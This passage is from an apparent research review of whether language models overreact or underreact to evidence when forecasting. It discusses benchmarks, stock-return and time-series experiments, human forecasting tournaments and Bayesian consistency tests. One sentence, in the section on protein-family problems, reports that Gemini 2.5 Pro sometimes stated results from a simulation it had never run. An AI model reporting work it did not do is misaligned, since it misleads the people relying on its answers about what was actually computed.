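The low probabilities may be partly reasonable. In the original data, only about 9% of Tahoe measurements show a significant change, and 9.7% of the gene and cell-line pairs in DepMap are dependencies. Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be true, but the standard prompts didn't tell the models this. A biologist who knew the field but not the benchmark would also start with low probabilities. Claude Opus 5 did much better on the genetic associations, with a Brier score of 0.202. Those associations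 come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, so a low starting point would be less natural there.

The artificial base rate explains the low probabilities well but not the low slopes. Selecting more true hypotheses multiplies the odds of every hypothesis in an area by roughly the same factor. β compares updates that start from similar probabilities, so this factor cancels out.

### Other ways the benchmark could exaggerate

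A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the evidence. They filled a third of the Tahoe pools with at least four significant related results, a third with one to three, and a third with none. In a random sample of experiments, many significant results would suggest that the gene responds easily to drugs. The number is much weaker evidence if a quota sets it regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. A model that didn't know about the quotas would give those results too much weight, even if it judged them as a good biologist would. The trained models had a chance to learn how the pools were built, and the others didn't. Some of the measured overreaction could therefore come from how the benchmark was built, and testing the models on randomly drawn evidence would show how much.

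Noise in the answers also pushes β down. For a perfectly calibrated model to get a slope of 0.13, noise would have to make up roughly seven-eighths of the variation in its updates. Noise can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3, though. Random errors cancel out when averaged over many results, but Qwen3 without reasoning had the largest average updates of any model, upwards on supporting evidence and downwards on contrary evidence. It is harder to say how much noise lowered the slopes of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Asking each of them the same question several times at every step would measure the noise.

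EDB-Bio shows overreaction to scientific data, but it leaves open how models react to news stories. Each result comes as a list of fields, such as the effect size, the p-value and the drug's chemical structure, and the prompt explains what the statistics mean. News stories rarely provide any of this. A model might react even more strongly to a story that leaves out the sample size, or it might discount the story because the numbers are missing.

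Even with these reservations, I think EDB-Bio is the best evidence for this view. Its hypotheses are real, the outcomes are known, and two of the models were among the most capable available in the summer of 2026. The quotas and the noise could explain part of the gap between the models' slopes and 1, but both would need to have large effects to explain updates eight times too large.

### Forecasts that follow recent stock returns

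Stock returns provide a different kind of test. Over short periods, individual stocks that have just done well tend to do slightly worse afterwards, a pattern researchers have known about for decades. A forecaster who predicts that these stocks will keep doing well is therefore reacting to recent returns in the wrong direction.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested GPT-4o on 1,283 online contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the following week. They gave the model 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without names or dates, so that it couldn't recall what had happened next. GPT-4o put the most weight on the three most recent weeks and progressively less on older ones. Since the returns tended to reverse, stocks the model ranked highly went on to do worse on average.

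The contestants made a similar mistake, but they put more weight on losses than on gains, while GPT-4o put more weight on recent gains. The correlation between the model's rankings and the average human rankings was only 0.28, so the model wasn't just reproducing what the contestants thought.

GPT-4o also made this extrapolation error when Chen and colleagues gave it price charts instead of numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar patterns when asked to forecast the whole US stock market.

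Gao and colleagues measured the weights on monthly returns. They gave Qwen3-32B the previous 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, again without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Their test covered 2016 to 2024 and contained 51,724 forecasts. The table compares the weight that the model put on past months with the relationship between those months and what actually happened:

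| Past month | Weight in the model's forecast | Weight in the actual return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most recent | 0.394 | −0.048 |
| One month earlier | 0.111 | −0.020 |
| Two months earlier | 0.035 | −0.026 |
| Eleven months earlier | 0.025 | −0.019 |

If one stock returned 10 percentage points more than another last month, and the two were otherwise alike, the model forecast that the higher-returning stock would return 3.9 points more next month. Such stocks actually returned about 0.5 points less, a marginally significant difference. Past returns explained 63% of the variation in the model's forecasts but less than 1% of the variation in actual returns, after adjusting for differences between companies and between months.

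These experiments may test how models continue a pattern rather than how they weigh evidence. The model gets a row of numbers and has to supply another, and continuing a visible pattern is close to what language models learn to do in training. In one check that supports this interpretation, Chen and colleagues relabelled the returns as quarterly changes in cash flow, and GPT-4o's forecasts hardly changed. A forecaster who considered what the numbers meant would have had some reason to treat the two differently.

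Past returns barely predict future ones, so the correct response to them is close to zero. The task therefore also leaves a model plenty of room to overreact and almost none to underreact. Overreaction here doesn't show how the same model would respond to strong evidence.

### Overreaction in artificial series

An experiment with artificial series avoids this one-sidedness because the researchers can vary how strongly a forecaster should react. Gao and colleagues adapted an experiment in which Afrouzi and colleagues asked about 207 people to forecast the random series described earlier, where the best forecast is the last value times the persistence, ρ. The random noise has a standard deviation of 20.

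The model sees 40 past values and forecasts the next two. It then sees the first of those two values and forecasts the second again. The revision is the difference between its two forecasts of that second value. As before, a negative b in the regression of errors on revisions indicates overreaction.

The table shows b for Qwen3-32B. For comparison, it also shows the standard deviations of the model's forecasts and of correct forecasts, and the b of a forecaster who always repeats the last value, which is −(1 − ρ)/2.

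| Persistence ρ | Standard deviation of correct forecasts | Standard deviation of the model's forecasts | Model's b | b from repeating the last value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0 | 18.9 | −0.456 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | −0.448 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | −0.365 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | −0.362 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | −0.315 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | No fixed value | 164.3 | −0.260 | 0 |

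All six values of b are statistically significant. As in the human experiment, the overreaction is strongest when the series has no persistence and weakest when it is most persistent.

In the top row, where ρ is 0, the best forecast is always zero, but the model's forecasts varied almost as much as the series itself. The value of b understates this error, because −0.456 seems to imply that about half of each revision was justified, although the latest value contained no information. The earlier forecast was also wrong, so moving away from it corrected an old error while introducing a new one.

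In the bottom row, the correct forecast was the last value, yet the model's b is still −0.260. The model may have assumed that each recent move would continue, or its forecasts may have scattered around the last value for unrelated reasons. Scatter with a standard deviation of about 15 would produce the same b. Gao and colleagues turned off random sampling, so any scatter must come from how the model responds to irrelevant details of the series. Either way, its revisions were too large, even though a strong reaction was correct here.

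The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the apparent overreaction. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the last value rather than the next value, to imitate how people read a graph. Answering "no change" to that prompt means repeating the last value, so a model with no idea what to expect would appear to treat every series as highly persistent. But Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o extrapolated more strongly when simulated returns were less persistent, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on this one prompt.

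### Do larger models avoid the error?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the same experiment on six models and got a more mixed result. They showed the models graphs, asked directly for the next values, and compared the persistence implied by each model's forecasts with the true ρ. Forecasts from the three smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much persistence, and the error was largest when ρ was low. But GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true values in one-step-ahead forecasts.

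This could mean that overreaction is a weakness of smaller models, which would fit the other evidence fairly well. GPT-4o overreacted in this experiment and in Chen and colleagues' contests, and Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized model. Bini and colleagues also gave twelve models ten questions about beliefs, including ones on base rates and sample sizes. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, while its smaller version did so on five and its predecessor on two. These questions come from well-known psychology papers, though, so the larger models may have recognised them.

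However, the larger models also treated the series as too persistent when they forecast five steps ahead. If ρ is 0.6, the correct five-step forecast is 8% of the last value, because the effect of that value shrinks at every step. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.8 will forecast 33%. Telling the larger models what kind of formula generated the series made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

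All the models in this comparison are now old, but Igoe and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have the same problem. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol still overreacted to experimental results, though they are much more capable than GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. A large model may therefore handle a simple series well but misjudge evidence in a field where it is harder to work out how much weight the evidence deserves.

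### Revisions in live economic forecasts

None of these experiments uses ordinary news. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In this six-month study, four models with web search estimated 16 US economic statistics, such as inflation and unemployment, before their official release. The models made a new estimate every hour for weeks or months. They couldn't have memorised the official figures, which didn't exist yet.

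GPT-5, the best of the four, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the study's overall score, and the models' revisions lined up with meaningful economic news. But a model could overreact badly and still score well, because the overall score uses only the last estimate before each release. It could jump too far after every news report, drift back within a few days, and finish with a good estimate.

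Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much money each model would have made by betting on its estimates every hour. This measure includes the earlier estimates, but profit depends on the market's prices as well as the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the revisions were the right size. The hourly estimates would suit the regression of errors on revisions that Gao and colleagues used. A negative coefficient would be much stronger evidence of overreaction to news than any result from stock returns or artificial series.

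## The case that language models move too little, judged against human forecasters

The claim that language models underreact rests mainly on Yuan and colleagues' comparison of small models with the Metaculus crowd. Two other studies support it less directly. In one, models' first opinions tended to become firmer as they reasoned, and in the other, two models gave answers that fell short of what their own numbers implied. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for overreaction, partly because it is hard to say how much a good forecaster should change an estimate.

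### How skilled people revise

The largest study of this question, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics. The forecasts came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteer forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time until a question resolved.

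The most accurate people revised often and in small steps. The main analysis covered 515 forecasters, who made an average of two forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points when they revised. Each season, the organisers named the top 2% superforecasters. After being named, the superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

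Forecasters who made small revisions and those who revised often were both more accurate, but for different reasons. Those who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started out no better than anyone else but improved as a question went on. Unlike small revisions, re-entering the same number was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

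By one test, human forecasters underreacted slightly, so not everyone should move less. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's last forecast on each question as if all of that person's revisions had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions by up to 30% made Brier scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the scores about 0.3% better. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

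The same forecasters moved too much according to the excess movement test, and only those who made small revisions moved about the right amount. The two results are compatible because the recalculation depends only on where a forecaster ended up relative to the start. Someone who goes from 50% to 70%, down to 45% and then up to 65% has moved 65 points in total, which may be too much, even though the net rise of 15 points may be too little.

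A language model that makes small updates could have a good prior that needs little correction, or it could be ignoring the news. We can't tell which from the size of its updates unless we also know how accurate its forecasts were before and after.

The Metaculus community forecast shifts whenever some users revise their forecasts or new people join. If 20 out of 100 forecasters respond to a story by going up 10 points and the others don't log in that week, a simple average rises by only 2 points. We should therefore expect such a forecast to change in small, steady steps even when individual members react strongly.

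### Where models stand against the best forecasters

Models used to be much worse than skilled people at forecasting, so a human crowd was a natural standard for them. The gap between them has since narrowed or closed. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, whose organisers release 500 forecasting questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction websites, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices and inflation figures.

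In October 2025 the superforecasters still led. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that, after adjusting for question difficulty, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By then several models had passed the median forecast from members of the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading AI systems had probably caught up. For example, the difference between the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI was well within the range of chance (p = 0.41).

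Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The company owns the Superforecaster trademark and so has a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. People also stayed ahead for longer in Metaculus's own contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat the bots in four consecutive quarters up to mid-2025, although the lead in one of them could have been chance.

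ForecastBench also provides little evidence about how models revise their forecasts, because it scores only accuracy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that resolved questions also lean towards the shortest time horizons. These leave less time for news to arrive.

On questions from prediction markets, some entrants can see the market price, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies the current price will appear to update very well, even though the traders did the updating. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026 and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none, human or AI, that had beaten the price they were given.

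If a model that forecasts about as well as the best people revises its estimate differently from an ordinary crowd, the model isn't necessarily wrong. But the models Yuan and colleagues tested were much smaller and weaker than the leaders on ForecastBench, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

### What the headlines did to small models' forecasts

Yuan and colleagues call their set of 1,613 question-and-headline pairs EvolveCast. They found the headlines through forecasters' comments, excluding those from bots and those shorter than 20 characters. They kept only questions with at least 100 individual forecasts so that the crowd's probability would be reasonably stable.

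One question asks whether the US Senate will weaken or abolish the filibuster before January 2029. If a forecaster commented on a senator's change of position, the model would get the headline that best matched the comment. This is a sensible way to find news that mattered to one forecaster, but the crowd may have moved because of something nobody mentioned.

The six models formed three pairs, each with an ordinary chat model and a version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers labelled each forecast update as up, down or unchanged, and counted how often the model's label matched the crowd's. The table shows the results when models stated their probabilities as a score from 1 to 10. For the last column, the models saw all the earlier headlines for the question as well as the latest one.

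| Model family and size | Ordinary version, latest headline | Reasoning version, latest headline | Reasoning version, all headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22% | 34% | 30% |

Calculating the probabilities from the models' output instead of asking for them gave almost the same results, between 21% and 34%.

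Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction of the update right but move much too little. The table doesn't support the claim about direction. Choosing among the three labels at random would match the crowd 33% of the time, whatever the crowd did. The best model reached 35%, and with 1,613 items a two-point lead could easily be luck. Four of the six models did clearly worse than random guessing.

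The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all, instead of asking for probabilities. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd 47% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter one 49%. Both rates are well above random guessing, so these models probably had some sense of what the news meant. But always giving the crowd's most common answer might have scored nearly as well, or better.

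### Does EvolveCast show underreaction?

The second half of the conclusion, that models move too little, is more plausible but hard to confirm from the published figures. When asked directly, the two larger reasoning models strongly favored "still", which is consistent with underreaction. The smallest one was erratic and often answered "up" when the crowd had gone down or stayed put.

The results on the size of updates are less clear. The models' changes typically differed from the crowd's by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models could have differed by moving too much or too little. Yuan and colleagues don't compare the average size of the models' updates with the crowd's, and they don't report how a hypothetical model that never updates would score. Either would show directly whether the models moved too much or too little.

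The answer scale probably made the models look less responsive than they were. A model that answers from 1 to 10 can move only in steps of about 10 percentage points, while the crowd can move by one point, and Yuan and colleagues counted even very small changes in stated probabilities as real movements. If the crowd goes from 62% to 63% after a minor story, a model that sensibly answers 6 both times is marked wrong, and it could agree with the crowd only by jumping a whole step. This could explain why some models scored below random guessing. It is also consistent with the models' improvement when the researchers asked for the direction outright, since the coarse scale no longer mattered.

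Some wrong answers may be due to the test's format and length rules rather than poor judgment. The researchers gave the lowest possible score to any reply that wasn't in the required format. They also limited replies to 1,024 tokens when asking for stated probabilities, so a model that reasoned at length could run out of space before answering.

The comparison is also difficult because the crowd had more news to react to. Yuan and colleagues measured the change in the crowd's forecast from the day a question opened to the day of the headline, which could cover weeks or months, while the model had only one headline, without the article.

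The test with all the earlier headlines partly corrects this, because it gives the model something closer to what the crowd had seen. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one, although it should have risen. When the researchers asked for the direction outright, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd hadn't moved, compared with 221 before.

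This looks more like overreaction than underreaction. After several headlines, the models changed their estimates when they shouldn't have, though they had tended not to change them after one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave old and new stories equal weight or were distracted by the longer text. The models may also have counted several headlines about one development as separate pieces of evidence.

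### Would larger models do the same?

The largest model in EvolveCast had eight billion parameters, and there are good reasons to doubt that leading models behave the same way. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models the same news summaries, up to 30 for each Metaculus question, and their accuracy still varied a good deal. GPT-4o-mini, probably the smallest of the 12, got a Brier score of 0.274, which is worse than always answering 50%. The other 11 scored between 0.207 and 0.135, the best score, which went to OpenAI's o3. All 12 models are old now, and o3 still trailed expert forecasters.

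In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues added the crowd's current probability to the prompt. This should have made the task much easier, but agreement didn't improve overall, and the 7-billion-parameter model's agreement fell from 35% to 31%. GPT-4.5, by contrast, copied the market price almost exactly on ForecastBench. Small models that can't use a good forecast in the prompt are probably also bad at using a headline, which is a different problem from giving evidence too little weight.

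EvolveCast is therefore reasonable evidence that small models make poor use of headlines, and weaker evidence that they underreact. It provides little evidence about models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which overreacted to biological results in Igoe and colleagues' test. Rerunning EvolveCast with leading models, full articles and probabilities from 0 to 100 would be a fairly cheap way to test whether those models underreact to news.

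### Opinions that harden during reasoning

He et al. calculated Martingale Scores for opinions that changed during a model's own reasoning. A positive score means that the model tends to become more sure of whatever it already thought.

They tested six models on three kinds of problem. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second was opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. In the third, the model acted as a senior reviewer and used a paper's abstract and the other reviewers' comments to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept it. The table shows the scores when models reasoned step by step without special instructions.

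| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these scores are statistically significant except GPT-4o's on forecasting. They look small because each describes a single step of reasoning. With a score of 0.10, a claim at 70% gains 2 points more in one step than a claim at 50%. If the score stayed the same for five steps, the gap between the two claims would grow from 20 points to 32.

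The researchers also varied the instructions. One version told models to argue only for their existing belief, and another told them to consider that they might be wrong. Across all three versions, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. As expected, the one-sided instructions raised GPT-4o's forecasting score, from 0.002 to 0.090. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's forecasting score from 0.076 to 0.007 but raised GPT-4o's slightly.

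Hardening was weakest on forecasting questions, the closest of the three to this report's subject. When two copies of a model debated each other, hardening disappeared on those questions. Twelve of the 18 scores were below zero, and none of the 18 was statistically significant. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group with extensive reasoning training, hardened less than the others overall.

On forecasting questions, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. In step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 went with one slightly worse. He and colleagues take this as a sign that entrenchment harms accuracy. The link held when they controlled for the model, the instructions and the type of problem, but it is still a correlation between set-ups. They found no convincing link for paper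 reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are rather arbitrary.

### A cautious first guess could look the same

A positive score can have causes other than stubbornness. Suppose a model's first estimates are hedged because it hasn't yet reasoned about the question, and they become more confident with reasoning. It initially assigns 60% to claims that are really 80% likely and 40% to claims that are really 20% likely. If one step of reasoning moves these estimates to 61% and 39%, its Martingale Score is 0.10, about the average for r/ChangeMyView. Yet both changes make the estimates more accurate, and larger changes in the same direction would have been better.

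This still breaks the rule that updates shouldn't be predictable, since the model could have started with a bolder guess. But the error is in the first estimate, not in how the model treated later arguments. If this were the full explanation, telling models to resist their first opinions would make their forecasts worse.

Outcomes on forecasting questions help somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. He and colleagues found that reasoning moved opinions slightly towards the truth on average, which fits the cautious guess. However, that can happen even when models become too confident. If 55% of a model's opinions are right and it raises its confidence in all of them from 50% to 70%, its forecasts move 2 percentage points closer to the truth on average, but its Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.27. Brier scores near 0.25 suggest that many of these opinions contained little information,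 so raising confidence in them probably wasn't justified. Regressing errors on revisions in the same data would show more directly whether the models moved too far or not far enough.

A further problem is that the scores partly reflect how a second model's estimates changed. That model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. The researchers instructed it to judge, as an "independent third-party observer", how likely the claim was to be true, and to give an initial probability before it read any of the reasoning. If GPT-4o starts near 50% and its probabilities move steadily toward the argument's conclusion over several steps, the score will be positive even if the model that wrote the argument never changed its own estimate.

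He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.88 and 0.72). The correlations make it unlikely that GPT-4o simply misread the text. But the other raters had the same task, so they could all have shifted their ratings gradually in response to the arguments, as GPT-4o could have.

### Is reasoning without new evidence an update?

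Under a strict application of Bayes' rule, thinking provides no evidence, so a model that learns nothing new should never change its probability. But a long calculation can reasonably change a person's mind by showing them what their information implied. The Martingale Score still makes sense in this case, because someone who can predict how their reasoning will change their estimate should already have changed it.

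But He and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the model's own reasoning, and they leave its response to outside evidence for later work. A model could become more confident in its first estimate when reasoning alone, yet revise that estimate sharply after reading a surprising report. Their results show how models could come to update too little on news, if greater confidence makes an estimate harder to shift, but not that models actually do so.

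### Answers that fall short of a model's own numbers

The remaining evidence uses neither human forecasts nor real outcomes. In September 2026, Vitali and Banaji, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a prior, a posterior and the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, then checked whether the numbers were consistent. They mainly studied whether models criticise people for reasoning from statistics about men and women, but the consistency check is relevant here.

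The model was first told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and it gave the probability that the man was the doctor. It was then told that one of them had recently performed surgery, and it gave a new probability. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions. Each model completed this task 420 times.

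Both models moved strongly in the right direction but stopped short of the answer implied by their own figures. When the man had performed surgery, GPT-4o's average probability that he was the doctor rose from 73% to 96%, and Claude's rose from 65% to 98%. The implied answer was 100% in almost every case. People who did the same task in an earlier study came closer to their implied answers. Their answers showed no significant difference from the implied ones when the man had performed surgery, and a small difference when the woman had.

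Claude said every time that 0% of nurses perform surgery. GPT-4o said so 99% of the time, compared with 35% of the people. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who does must be the doctor, so the models' figures implied an answer of 100%. Their answers could fall below 100% but not exceed it, so the test could detect underreaction but not overreaction.

A 0% estimate might also just mean "very few". In GPT-4o's median answers, the evidence that the man performed surgery raised the probability that he was a doctor from 73% to 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 7. GPT-4o estimated that 34% of male doctors perform surgery, so if we read its 0% for male nurses as 1%, the ratio should have been 34 and the final probability about 99%. Measured in decibans, GPT-4o used a little over half of the evidence, although a difference between 95% and 99% would rarely matter in practice. Its answers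 would have been consistent if it had estimated that about 5% of male nurses perform surgery.

Claude's probability fell short of what its own figures implied only when it gave the probability before saying that nurses never perform surgery. When it gave the figures for doctors and nurses first, it answered 100% in all 210 sessions, as those figures required. Claude could evidently use its own numbers once they were in the conversation, so its inconsistency is only weak evidence that it undervalues what it reads.

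A less decisive clue would make this a fairer test. The original 2019 experiment with people by Cao and colleagues also used clues such as giving a patient a sponge bath or performing CPR, which both doctors and nurses might do. With such clues, a model's answer could be higher or lower than the implied one.

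## The case that the error depends on the task and the strength of the evidence

Models may have no single bias. The same model could overreact to a faint clue and underreact to a decisive one, or weigh the same facts differently depending on how they are written. Findings of overreaction and underreaction could then both be correct for the tasks tested. Good evidence supports the claim that a model's error changes with the format of the evidence, the question and the amount of reasoning. Much less evidence supports the more specific claim that models overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

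### How one rule could produce both errors

Here is a made-up example. Suppose a model always moves in the right direction, by 2 decibans plus half the true weight of the evidence:

| True weight (decibans) | Model's update (decibans) | Response ratio | Correct answer from 50% | Model's answer from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 61% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 91% | 83% |

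The model overreacts to evidence weaker than 4 decibans (a likelihood ratio of about 2.5) and underreacts to stronger evidence. A researcher who used only evidence worth 2 decibans would therefore conclude that the model overreacts, and one who used only evidence worth 10 would conclude that it underreacts. A researcher who used equal numbers of items worth 2 and 6 decibans would find no error on average, because the model would treat them as worth 3 and 5.

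Existing studies use evidence of very different strengths. Most of the results in EDB-Bio are weak or irrelevant, and models overreacted to them. The news that someone had performed surgery was worth about 15 decibans by GPT-4o's own figures, and GPT-4o updated its estimate too little. But these studies also used different models and kinds of question, so the strength of the evidence is only one possible reason for the difference in results.

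### Weak and strong signals in people

People do seem to respond in this compressed way. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Participants started with two equally likely possibilities, then saw a signal with a known probability of being right. If a signal is right 75% of the time, the possibility it points to has a 75% chance of being true.

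Participants went too far when signals were right less than 60% of the time and not far enough when they were right at least two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The researchers summarised the pattern with a formula, in which strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table converts the formula into decibans and probabilities.

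| How often the signal is right | True weight (decibans) | Perceived weight (decibans) | Answer the formula predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 64% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 75% | 4.8 | 4.1 | 72% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 7.0 | 83% |

This may explain why psychologists saw conservatism for so long. Augenblick and colleagues checked a survey of more than 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers and found that the signal was right at least 60% of the time in every one. Nearly all the earlier evidence therefore came from the range where people underreact or are roughly correct.

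Their explanation is that people have only a rough sense of how strong a signal is, so they judge it to be closer to moderate strength than it is. In support of this, participants who did worse on a test of careful thinking made larger errors in both directions, and participants with more practice at the task made smaller ones.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the true strength of each piece of news. They used the time left before an event as a proxy for strength, since today's news is usually weak evidence about share prices in three months but strong evidence about prices tomorrow. The probabilities implied by prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when expiry was far away, but by the right amount or too little within about two weeks of expiry. Betting on more than 20,000 sporting events showed the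 same broad pattern.

To test for it, the researchers regressed average movement on average uncertainty removed. In a rational market, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1, but they found a constant above 0 and a slope below 1. Anyone with a language model's daily forecasts on many questions could run the same regression, after correcting for noise because it would also raise the constant.

If models behave like this for the same reason, their errors should be largest when the strength of the evidence is hard to judge and mostly disappear when a model can calculate it.

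### Judging a cause and predicting the next result

The error also depends on the question asked. In Fan, Liang and Peng's experiment on imaginary firms, people tended to underreact to signals when judging whether a firm was good, and to overreact to the same signals when forecasting its next result.

Suppose half of all firms are good, and that good firms have a strong quarter 70% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. After one strong quarter, the chance that a firm is good is 70%, but the chance that its next quarter is strong is only 58%, because even good firms have weak quarters. Someone who estimates these chances at 62% and 64% has underreacted in the first estimate and overreacted in the second. The two estimates are also inconsistent, since a 62% chance that the firm is good implies about a 55% chance of another strong quarter.

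Some of the disagreement about models could come from the kind of question they were asked. In the studies of stock returns and artificial series, models had to predict the next number, and they overreacted. They underreacted in the hospital experiment, where they had to say which of two people was the doctor. But Yuan and colleagues asked small models to forecast events and concluded that the models updated too little, so the kind of question can't explain all of the disagreement.

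*Same Answer, Different Future* makes a more direct comparison. The researchers gave models a record of 64 coin tosses and measured their beliefs both by the probability the models assigned to heads as the next item in the sequence and by their stated estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. On either measure, an ideal observer's estimate would rise by 0.97 percentage points for each additional percentage point of heads in the record.

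In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-item probability rose by 0.74 points. The stated estimates of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters rose by only 0.02 to 0.32 points. These estimates followed the record much more closely when the prompt gave the counts of heads and tails instead of the tosses. Qwen3-8B's estimate also followed the record almost perfectly after the model wrote out a count of the heads. A researcher could therefore find a strong reaction or almost none in the same small model, depending on whether they measured its next-item probability or its stated estimate.

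### Early tests of whether models are Bayesian

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether models follow Bayes' rule at all. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compared ChatGPT with people on a classic task, in which someone draws balls from one of two cages and the participant says which cage they came from. This task measures choices rather than the size of updates, so a model that exaggerated the evidence from every draw would still choose correctly when both cages are equally likely to begin with.

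Falck and colleagues' test with invented data had already produced mixed results. In other coin-toss experiments, a series of observed tosses affected a model's next-toss probabilities more than a stated bias did. *Same Answer, Different Future* suggests this is partly because, in some models, a stated bias barely affects those probabilities and shows up mainly in the models' explicit estimates.

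### When the model can calculate the answer

Current models can update almost perfectly when the prompt contains everything they need. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein families so that models couldn't rely on memory. Each problem gave the model eight possible families, a prior over them, the results of up to six experiments, and the exact formulas linking families to results.

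Without written reasoning, all five models tested did badly. The newer ones often identified the most likely family but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer, and the usual method is to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could run code, its answers were close to correct.

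Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a task that falls between these problems and ordinary evidence. The model sees a table of past cases, each with some yes-or-no features and an outcome, and gives the probability of the outcome in a new case. It also makes a decision about the new case at each of nine cost levels. This let the researchers separate losses due to a wrong probability, which they call belief loss, from losses due to a poor choice given that probability.

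With no features or one, GPT-5.5 had no loss of either kind when set to medium reasoning. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, when set to high. Losses first appeared in tables with three features and were larger with five, mainly because of wrong probabilities. Belief loss was also the main problem for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with five features, even at high effort.

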